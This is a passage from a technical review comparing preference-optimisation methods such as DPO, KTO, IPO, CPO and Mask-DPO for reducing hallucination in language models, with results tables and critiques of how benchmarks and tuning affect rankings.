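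The improvement also largely disappeared on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general prompts. With the same judge, F-DPO lowered the hallucination rate for four models and raised it for three. On Qwen3-8B, which had improved fivefold on the held-out prompts, the rate rose from 0.017 to 0.030.

Results on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions do not depend on the judge. On Qwen2.5-14B, DPO lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 47.2%, while F-DPO raised it to 58.5%. These results support the claim that the two methods had different effects more strongly than the claim that F-DPO improved the model's knowledge, because the wording of the options can give away the answer.

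### Answers that mix true and false sentences

Correcting the label of a whole answer does not help when both answers contain errors. If each sentence in the two 20-claim biographies from the CPO example makes one claim, DPO tends to raise the probability of the six false sentences in the chosen biography and lower that of the ten true sentences in the rejected one.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, remove those 16 sentences from the calculation. Their method replaces DPO's margin with

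m = (sum of log-ratios of the correct sentences in y⁺) − (sum of log-ratios of the wrong sentences in y⁻)

Each sentence's log-ratio is conditional on the prompt and the sentences before it. The excluded sentences stay in the model's context, but training no longer directly raises or lowers their probability.

Mask-DPO also changes how training treats errors that the two answers share, such as the same wrong birth year. DPO raises the probability of the false sentence in the chosen biography and lowers it in the rejected one, so the two effects roughly cancel. Mask-DPO ignores the sentence in the chosen biography and only lowers its probability in the rejected one. A true sentence that appears in both becomes more probable, because Mask-DPO ignores it in the rejected biography.

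Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of its own answers to 8,046 questions. ANAH-v2, a model trained to detect hallucinations, marked each sentence right or wrong. The in-domain test had 177 questions on new topics, and the out-of-domain test had 183 biographies. The table includes Tian and colleagues' FactTune, which ranks its pairs by FActScore.

| Training | In-domain: ANAH-v2 score | In-domain: FActScore | Biographies: FActScore | Facts per biography: correct / wrong |
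|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.19 | 19.43 | 30.29 | 16.83 / 31.57 |
| FactTune | 56.83 | 22.67 | 37.97 | 15.93 / 23.97 |
| DPO on the ANAH-v2 pairs | 68.44 | 23.43 | – | – |
| Mask-DPO | 77.53 | 25.56 | 39.39 | 12.16 / 15.24 |

Mask-DPO beat ordinary DPO on the same pairs by 9 points on ANAH-v2, but by only 2 on FActScore. ANAH-v2 had also labelled the training data, so the 9-point gain probably overstates the benefit. The choice of labeller also mattered. FactTune and the unmasked baseline both use ordinary DPO, but their ANAH-v2 scores differ by almost 12 points, which is more than masking added.

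On biographies, Mask-DPO halved the number of wrong facts but also removed more than a quarter of the correct ones. FactTune scored only 1.4 points lower and kept nearly all the correct facts. There is no biography result for ordinary DPO on the ANAH-v2 pairs, so it is unclear how much of Mask-DPO's gain outside its training domain came from masking.

Mask-DPO also scored higher when its training questions covered more topics. Trained on a third of the questions, it scored 69.03 with one question on each of 2,682 topics and 65.04 with three on each of 894. Low variety may therefore be a weakness of biography sets such as Yuan and colleagues', which may cover only about 60 people.

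KTO can use labels for individual sentences more directly, because it does not need pairs. Huang and Chen (2024), in *FactAlign*, treat each sentence as a separate answer to a prompt made up of the question and all the preceding sentences. Doing this with DPO would require two alternative sentences after the same opening text. Their full loss is

L = L_KTO + λ L_fKTO

L_KTO applies to whole answers and L_fKTO to sentences, so the two terms can conflict. If a poor answer contains a true sentence, L_KTO lowers that sentence's probability and L_fKTO raises it, and the result depends on λ. Mask-DPO would leave the sentence out of the loss.

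Amatya and colleagues tested Huang and Chen's released FactAlign model, which was built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On 190 prompts, the average number of unsupported claims per answer fell from 14.7 to 12.0, while supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4. Unlike Mask-DPO, FactAlign reduced errors without losing correct facts, probably because it labels a whole answer good or bad using a score that increases with both the number and the share of supported facts. When Amatya and colleagues retrained the method on a smaller model without its general preference data, the score fell by 2.6 points instead of rising. They tested the whole method, so their results do not isolate the effect of the sentence-level term.

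Online reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new answers throughout training, has the same difficulty with mixed answers because it usually gives every token in an answer the same credit. That credit depends on how the answer's reward compares with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) proposes reversing the sign of the credit for false sentences in answers with positive credit and for true sentences in answers with negative credit. If an answer gets a credit of +0.8 but one sentence contradicts the evidence, the tokens in that sentence get −0.8. This method therefore trains against a wrong sentence in a good answer, whereas Mask-DPO would only ignore it.

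### Who wrote the answers

Gu and colleagues also varied the source of the answers, keeping Mask-DPO as the loss. The starting model scored 49.19 on the in-domain test.

| Source of the answers in the pairs | ANAH-v2 score | FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| The model being trained | 77.53 | 25.56 |
| A different model, InternLM2-7B | 59.43 | 21.33 |
| The model being trained, with a reference document for chosen answers only | 39.43 | 16.16 |

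Using another model's answers lowered the score by 18 points, twice the drop from removing the mask. Adding a reference document caused a larger drop and left the trained model less factual than the starting model, even though the document should have made the chosen answers more accurate. On the 177 test questions, the trained model wrote 1,347 wrong sentences and 877 correct ones, compared with 476 and 461 for the starting model.

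Gu and colleagues suggest that the mismatch between the prompts caused the damage. Plausibly, the chosen answers contained details that the model could supply only with the document, and training it to write equally detailed answers without the document may have taught it to invent them. If so, even true chosen answers can make a model less factual when they contain facts it has not learned. FLAME, the DPO method that Amatya and colleagues rebuilt, is designed to avoid this by using the model's own answers to factual questions in its SFT stage.

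A model's own answers also become outdated as training changes the model. With a fixed set of pairs, DPO may keep lowering the probability of errors the model no longer makes, while new errors never appear in the data. Online reinforcement learning avoids this by generating and scoring new answers at each step.

Chen and colleagues used this approach to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before giving long factual answers. They gave each answer in the required format a reward of

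F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μJ

Here T is the number of claims, F is the number of supported ones, and J is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. The λ term discourages the model from avoiding errors by writing less. If λ is 0.1, an answer with 9 claims, all supported, scores 1.13 before the J term is added, while one with 40 supported claims out of 50 scores 1.16. Scoring fresh answers also has to be fast, and Chen and colleagues cut the time to check one answer from about two minutes to under five seconds.

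On average across six tests, their model's hallucination rate was 23.1 percentage points lower than the starting model's, and its answers contained 23% more correct facts. This large gain reflects the whole procedure, including SFT on reasoning examples and a reward for detail, so it does not measure how much better fresh answers are than fixed pairs.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives another argument for online training, which is that methods trained on fixed data, including FactAlign and Mask-DPO, often favour precision over recall and make models too cautious. Mask-DPO's model gave fewer correct facts, which supports this, but FactAlign's released model and Yuan and colleagues' DPO-trained LLaMA-3 both gave more than before. Chen and colleagues found that online training on precision alone made answers shorter and less detailed. The problem therefore seems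 to depend more on what the labels or rewards measure than on whether the answers are freshly generated.

Amatya and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of the two approaches, covering two methods that use stored answers and three that use online reinforcement learning. They call Chen and colleagues' method FactGRPO.

| Method | Answers used in training | Biographies: precision | Correct facts per biography | TruthfulQA accuracy (written answers) |
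|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.1% | 12.0 | 41.6% |
| FLAME (DPO) | stored | 33.8% | 10.6 | 42.4% |
| FactAlign (KTO) | stored | 34.3% | 11.7 | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | fresh | 28.1% | 11.3 | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | fresh | 34.2% | 10.1 | 23.1% |
| FAITH | fresh | 37.4% | 0.4 | 17.0% |

Fresh answers brought no general advantage. FAITH's high precision on biographies comes from giving answers about three words long. SFT alone had already lowered TruthfulQA scores to 23.6% for FactGRPO and 16.5% for FAITH, so the large falls of these two methods on that benchmark are not evidence against online training. In the four methods whose SFT stage Amatya and colleagues tested separately, the later DPO or reinforcement learning stage changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points.

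These runs were smaller than the originals, and each method had its own prompts, scorer and reward. FactGRPO ran for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published training, and updated only a small set of added parameters. In its original test setup, it raised precision on biographies by 1.1 points, compared with 21.2 in Chen and colleagues' results. The comparison therefore does not show whether longer online training would outperform DPO on fixed pairs if both used the same prompts and scorer.

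## General preference data, starting models and tuning

Most developers who run preference training use general pairs, in which the chosen answer is the more helpful one, rather than pairs built around factual accuracy. They also tune the learning rate and β separately for each loss. The five-way comparison on biographies did neither, so its ranking may not carry over to ordinary practice.

### TruthfulQA scores after tuning

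Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, compared their method with eight others, including SLiC-HF, DPO, IPO, CPO and KTO. All four of their settings used prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 61,000 general preference pairs. In the two "Base" settings, they ran SFT on a base model, Mistral-7B or Llama-3-8B, using UltraChat conversations, and then trained on UltraFeedback's own pairs. In the two "Instruct" settings, they started from chat models that Mistral and Meta had already tuned. Each chat model wrote five answers to every prompt, and a ranking model, PairRM, picked the best as chosen and the worst as rejected.

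Meng and colleagues searched four learning rates for every loss, from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, as well as three values of β for DPO, CPO and KTO and four values of τ for IPO. *Explicit Preference Optimization* cautions that KTO can benefit from an extra coefficient to tune. KTO did not have that advantage here because they fixed both of its weights at 1.

The table gives TruthfulQA scores. For the last column, they repeated the Llama-3-Instruct setting with a stronger ranking model, ArmoRM.

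| Training | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct | Llama-3-Instruct, ArmoRM labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 40.35 | 66.81 | 45.33 | 51.66 | 51.66 |
| SLiC-HF | 48.36 | 65.30 | 54.95 | 53.23 | 56.36 |
| DPO | 53.06 | 66.71 | 53.48 | 59.01 | 56.33 |
| IPO | 45.44 | 67.36 | 54.20 | 54.64 | 58.12 |
| CPO | 47.07 | 67.38 | 54.29 | 54.01 | 55.62 |
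| KTO | 56.60 | 68.45 | 55.76 | 58.15 | 55.56 |

KTO scores highest of the five in three of the four original settings, and DPO in the fourth. Most of these leads are small. With 817 questions, and again assuming a correlation of 0.5 between two models' results, the 95% margin of error for a difference is at most about 3.4 points. KTO's 3.5-point lead over DPO on Mistral-Base is just outside that margin, while its leads in the other two settings are about 1 point.

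The starting model had a larger effect than the loss. All five losses added between 8 and 10.5 points on Llama-3-Base, but none changed the score by more than 1.7 points on Mistral-Instruct.

Changing the labeller also changed the order of the losses on TruthfulQA. With ArmoRM's labels, IPO came first and KTO last, though only 2.6 points apart. DPO's TruthfulQA score fell by 2.7 points, even though the better labels raised its length-corrected win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 chat test from 40.3% to 48.2%. KTO's standing also differed between the two tests, and it trailed DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 2 to 7 points in all four original settings. Developers could therefore choose a different loss depending on whether they use chat scores or TruthfulQA.

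The SLiC-HF row is not a result for hinge-loss DPO, because SLiC-HF has no reference model.

### Why a higher score need not mean more knowledge

The usual multiple-choice score on TruthfulQA, called MC2, comes from the probabilities the model gives to a fixed list of true and false answers:

score = P_true / (P_true + P_false)

P_true is the total probability of the true answers on the list, and P_false is the total for the false ones. The score does not cover answers the model writes itself. In tests by Chaduvula and colleagues, ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate of those answers in several models.

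A change in style can change the score even if the model has learned nothing about the question. Suppose a question has one true answer of 15 tokens and one false answer of 5, and the model assigns them equal probability, for a score of 50%. If training makes this kind of prose more probable, adding 0.05 nats to every token's log-probability, the true answer gains 0.75 nats and the false one 0.25, and the score rises to 62%.

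The size of the gains surprised Meng and colleagues, who hypothesise that UltraFeedback contains examples that emphasise truthfulness. If they are right, the model may have learned to prefer facts it already knew over popular errors, which is useful but differs from learning new facts. Any overlap between UltraFeedback's prompts and the test questions would raise the scores too.

Results on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, also suggest that the models gained little knowledge. In the four original settings, the five losses changed the MMLU score by less than 1 point in 19 of the 20 runs. The exception was DPO on Mistral-Base, which lost 1.6 points.

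Even a flat MMLU score can hide damage. Meng and colleagues' usual version of MMLU puts five solved examples in the prompt. On that version, SimPO with ArmoRM labels lowered Llama-3-Instruct's score only from 67.1% to 66.5%. They later tested what appears to be the same model without examples, and its score had dropped from 61.7% to 54.9%. The learning rate was responsible for most of the loss:

| SimPO on Llama-3-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU without examples | School mathematics without examples |
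|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.0 | 61.7 | 78.5 |
| Learning rate 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 62.6 | 77.9 |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 62.3 | 77.0 |
| Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 53.7 | 54.9 | 57.4 |

Knowledge therefore suffered most at the learning rate that was best for chat. Gemma-2-9B, a chat model from Google, did not have this problem. Its MMLU score was 72.7% before training and stayed between 71.5% and 72.2% at three learning rates up to 10⁻⁶. It is unknown whether DPO, IPO, CPO and KTO cause a similar hidden loss on Llama-3, since the test without examples covered only SimPO on that model.

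### Three starting points

In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) compared three starting models by training each on UltraFeedback: the pretrained Mistral-7B, a version of it after SFT on UltraChat, and the chat model Mistral-7B-Instruct. They used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a β of 0.1 for every loss. The table gives the models' TruthfulQA scores.

| Training | From the SFT model | From the raw model | From the chat model |
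|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on UltraChat, no preference training | 43.73 | 43.73 | 49.46 |
| DPO | 44.78 | 51.20 | 68.22 |
| IPO | 41.37 | 52.28 | 66.97 |
| CPO | 45.10 | 50.04 | 63.90 |
| KTO | 45.90 | 52.98 | 66.97 |

Saeidi and colleagues emphasise that KTO and IPO beat SFT by 17.5 points when training started from the chat model. The arithmetic is correct, but DPO beat SFT by more, 18.8 points. More importantly, the SFT score of 49.46 comes from the chat model after further SFT on UltraChat, a step the preference-trained models skipped, so it is not the score of the untouched chat model.

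In Meng and colleagues' tests, the chat model scored 66.81 before any further tuning. KTO and IPO each raised that score by 0.2 points and DPO raised it by 1.4, while CPO lowered it by 2.9 and SFT by 17.4. Almost all of the preference methods' reported advantage over SFT therefore comes from SFT lowering the score.

This correction depends on comparing scores from two papers. Both name the same checkpoint, version 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, and both test it without examples in the prompt. Saeidi and colleagues specify MC2. Meng and colleagues say only that they follow the protocol of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which also uses MC2. Differences in software or prompt format could still shift a score by a few points, but a 17-point shift is implausible because the two papers report similar scores for this model after preference training: 68.2 and 66.7 for DPO, 67.0 and 67.4 for IPO,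 and 67.0 and 68.5 for KTO.

SFT on UltraChat also seems to have lowered the other models' scores. Every loss scored 5 to 11 points higher when training started from the raw model than when it started from the SFT model. Within each column, the best and worst losses were at most 4.5 points apart. However, without SFT, DPO and IPO did poorly on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, while KTO and CPO did about as well as the SFT model.

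The first column can also be compared with Meng and colleagues' Mistral-Base setting, which used the same raw model, SFT dataset and preference dataset. Of the four shared losses, KTO came first and IPO last in both, but the sizes of the gains were very different. KTO added 16.3 points in Meng and colleagues' experiment and 2.2 in Saeidi and colleagues'. Tuning may explain part of this, but batch size also differed, and neither paper isolates the cause. Saeidi and colleagues updated the model after every 8 pairs, or about 7,900 times in one pass through the data, while Meng and colleagues used batches of 128, which gave about 480 updates.

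Saeidi and colleagues also varied the number of pairs. All four losses did best on MT-Bench with between 1,000 and 10,000 pairs, out of about 63,000. As in Yuan and colleagues' test with biographies, scores may have been lower with more pairs because of the extra updates rather than the extra pairs themselves.

### Judging the accuracy of written answers

Multiple-choice tests don't measure the accuracy of answers that a model writes itself. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) used a larger model, LLaMA-3.1-70B, as a judge to compare each answer with a reference answer. The paper's factuality score is the percentage of answers that the judge rated at least as accurate and complete as the reference.

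The experiments started from LLaMA-7B after SFT and used about 20,000 training pairs, roughly half about following instructions and half about safety. They compared DPO, KTO and ORPO with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for training with a reward model. The in-domain test came from the same source as the instruction pairs. One out-of-domain test used the general prompts of AlpacaEval, and another used harder instructions with several steps. The table gives results at temperature 1.0, and its last column is the percentage of AlpacaEval answers that the judge found at least as concise as the reference.

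| Training | Factuality: in-domain | Factuality: AlpacaEval | Factuality: multi-step | Conciseness: AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 74.0 | 60.5 | 75.8 | 48.7 |
| PPO | 77.6 | 58.9 | 75.4 | 56.1 |
| DPO | 76.5 | 66.2 | 85.0 | 25.6 |
| ORPO | 77.6 | 62.1 | 81.1 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 79.7 | 66.9 | 85.8 | 31.9 |

Janiak and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO are the most robust for factuality on new kinds of prompt. DPO and KTO lead SFT and PPO by more than the choice of test questions would usually produce, but they are less than 1 point apart from each other on both out-of-domain tests.

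Answer length could also explain the factuality order on AlpacaEval, which is almost the exact reverse of the conciseness order, with only DPO and KTO swapped. A judge that gives credit for completeness will tend to favour longer answers, whether or not a larger share of their statements is true. The judge also agreed with human raters on factuality only 77.6% of the time.

A fourth test avoids this problem. The models summarised Reddit posts, and a separate classifier checked each summary for unsupported claims. At temperature 0.1, the classifier passed between 82.8% and 83.2% of the summaries from every model in the table, including the one trained with SFT only. Preference training made no visible difference to accuracy when the source text was in the prompt.

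PPO's ranking at low temperature is also uncertain. Janiak and colleagues report its AlpacaEval factuality at temperature 0.1 as 58.9% in one table, but the error rate in another table implies 65.7%, about the same as KTO's 65.8%.

On Qwen2, a second base model, the reported drop in factuality from the in-domain test to AlpacaEval was 0.3 points for KTO and 6.8 for DPO. On LLaMA-7B, DPO had the smaller drop, 10.3 points against KTO's 12.8. Even by this measure, then, the ranking of the two losses depends on the base model.

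### How much tuning removes

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned eight losses on models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. For most losses, they tried at least six values of β with up to four learning rates. They fault Saeidi and colleagues for using a fixed β and a single model size. Their tests cover summaries, chat and mathematics but not factuality, and include DPO and IPO but not KTO, CPO or the hinge loss.

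On summaries of Reddit posts, seven of the eight losses ended with win rates between 90.2% and 92.6%, compared with 35.6% for SFT alone. The eighth, Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning (ASFT), reached 87.2%. Tuning β had raised ASFT's win rate by 43 points. Without tuning, ASFT would have looked far worse than DPO, although most of the gap was due to β.

DPO and IPO needed different coefficients to do equally well:

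| Task and starting model | Best β for DPO | Best τ for IPO | IPO's target margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.05 | 0.005 | 100 nats |
| Chat, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.01 | 0.001 | 500 nats |
| Chat, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.003 | 0.001 | 500 nats |
| Chat, Mistral 7B | 0.005 | 0.001 | 500 nats |

Gorbatovski and colleagues use β for IPO's coefficient, which has the same role as τ, and do not average the loss over tokens. The best τ for IPO was between a third and a tenth of the best β for DPO, roughly in line with the ratio of a quarter from Tang and colleagues' approximation.

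With these settings, IPO performed about as well as DPO. On Llama 3.1 8B, IPO won 19.1% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a test of difficult chat requests, and DPO won 19.0%. On Mistral 7B, IPO had the best length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score of all eight losses. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, IPO had trailed DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 3 to 7 points in every original setting. The lowest τ they tried was 0.01. If their code also summed over tokens, their search missed the values of τ where IPO does best, so even tuned comparisons depend on the range searched.

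One difference between the losses remained after tuning. On Llama 3.1 8B, models trained with the four losses that compare the two answers in a pair, including DPO and IPO, scored between 19.0% and 21.5% on ArenaHard. Models trained with the four that evaluate each answer separately scored between 13.5% and 17.3%. Of the 70 ways to divide eight losses into two groups of four, this one gave the largest gap, which would happen by chance about 1.4% of the time. Mistral 7B showed the same split, but the 3-billion-parameter model did not show it clearly.

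Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to how each kind of loss affects a prompt's average score. DPO pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down equally, so the two pushes cancel in the average. A loss that scores answers separately usually pushes them unequally and uses some of the model's capacity to move the average. The researchers expect this to matter only for tasks of intermediate difficulty, because easy tasks leave spare capacity and neither kind of loss achieves much on very hard ones.

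KTO shares this property. In the example with two biographies, it pushes the good one up by 0.025 per nat and the bad one down by 0.021, whereas DPO pushes each by 0.027. The explanation therefore predicts that KTO will trail DPO on chat, as it did in Meng and colleagues' experiments, but it does not explain why KTO often led on TruthfulQA.

The kind of preference pair can also reverse the ranking of DPO and KTO. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained on general preferences, KTO did far better than DPO at school mathematics. In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) instead used pairs of correct and faulty steps in mathematical solutions, and found that DPO did better than KTO and ORPO.

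Gorbatovski and colleagues also varied the amount of SFT data used before preference training. With 5 to 10% of UltraChat, or about 10,000 to 21,000 conversations, the models reached at least 95% of the chat score they achieved with the full dataset. With less SFT data, DPO and IPO did better than most of the other losses, perhaps because both use a reference model.

These results do not show that tuning would make models trained with these losses equally factual, because a model tuned for chat can lose knowledge, as SimPO's results on Llama-3 suggest. To compare factuality fairly, each loss's settings would have to be chosen by a factuality score on separate questions.

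### Conditions that favour each objective

The table combines these results with those from the earlier experiments on factuality pairs, article questions and translation. "Strength" means how strong the evidence is that the objective is better under that condition.

| Condition | Objective favoured | Strength and main reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Data format:** single answers labelled good or bad | KTO | Strong on convenience, since the others need pairs; weak on accuracy |
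| **Data format:** general preference pairs, judged on chat | DPO or IPO over losses that score answers separately | Moderate; two larger models agree, but Gorbatovski and colleagues did not test KTO |
| **Label noise:** a few wrong labels that conflict with the rest | KTO | Weak; this follows from the shape of the loss, without a direct factuality test |
| **Label noise:** many true answers marked rejected | None of DPO, IPO and KTO | Moderate; none beat the starting model, and Yamamoto and Kawahara gained more by correcting the labels |
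| **Starting model:** Mistral-7B after SFT | KTO | Moderate for TruthfulQA; KTO led in two studies, but one lead was under 1 point |
| **Starting model:** already tuned for chat | No consistent winner | Moderate; DPO, IPO or KTO led on TruthfulQA, depending on the model and the labeller |
| **Starting model:** very little SFT | DPO or IPO | Weak; chat scores only |
| **Learning rate:** 5 × 10⁻⁷, best checkpoint | No clear difference between DPO, IPO and KTO | Moderate; within 0.4 points on article questions |
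| **Learning rate:** 5 × 10⁻⁷, end of a long run | DPO or KTO over token-averaged IPO | Moderate; a large gap, but one run per loss |
| **Test:** new biographies | DPO, CPO or hinge-loss DPO | Moderate; consistent on two models, but without separate tuning |
| **Test:** false-premise questions | No consistent winner | Moderate; the order changed between LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 |
| **Test:** written answers to new instructions | DPO or KTO over PPO | Weak; Janiak and colleagues' judge may have rewarded length |
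| **Test:** translation quality | CPO over DPO | Moderate; adding the likelihood term to DPO gave most of the same gain |
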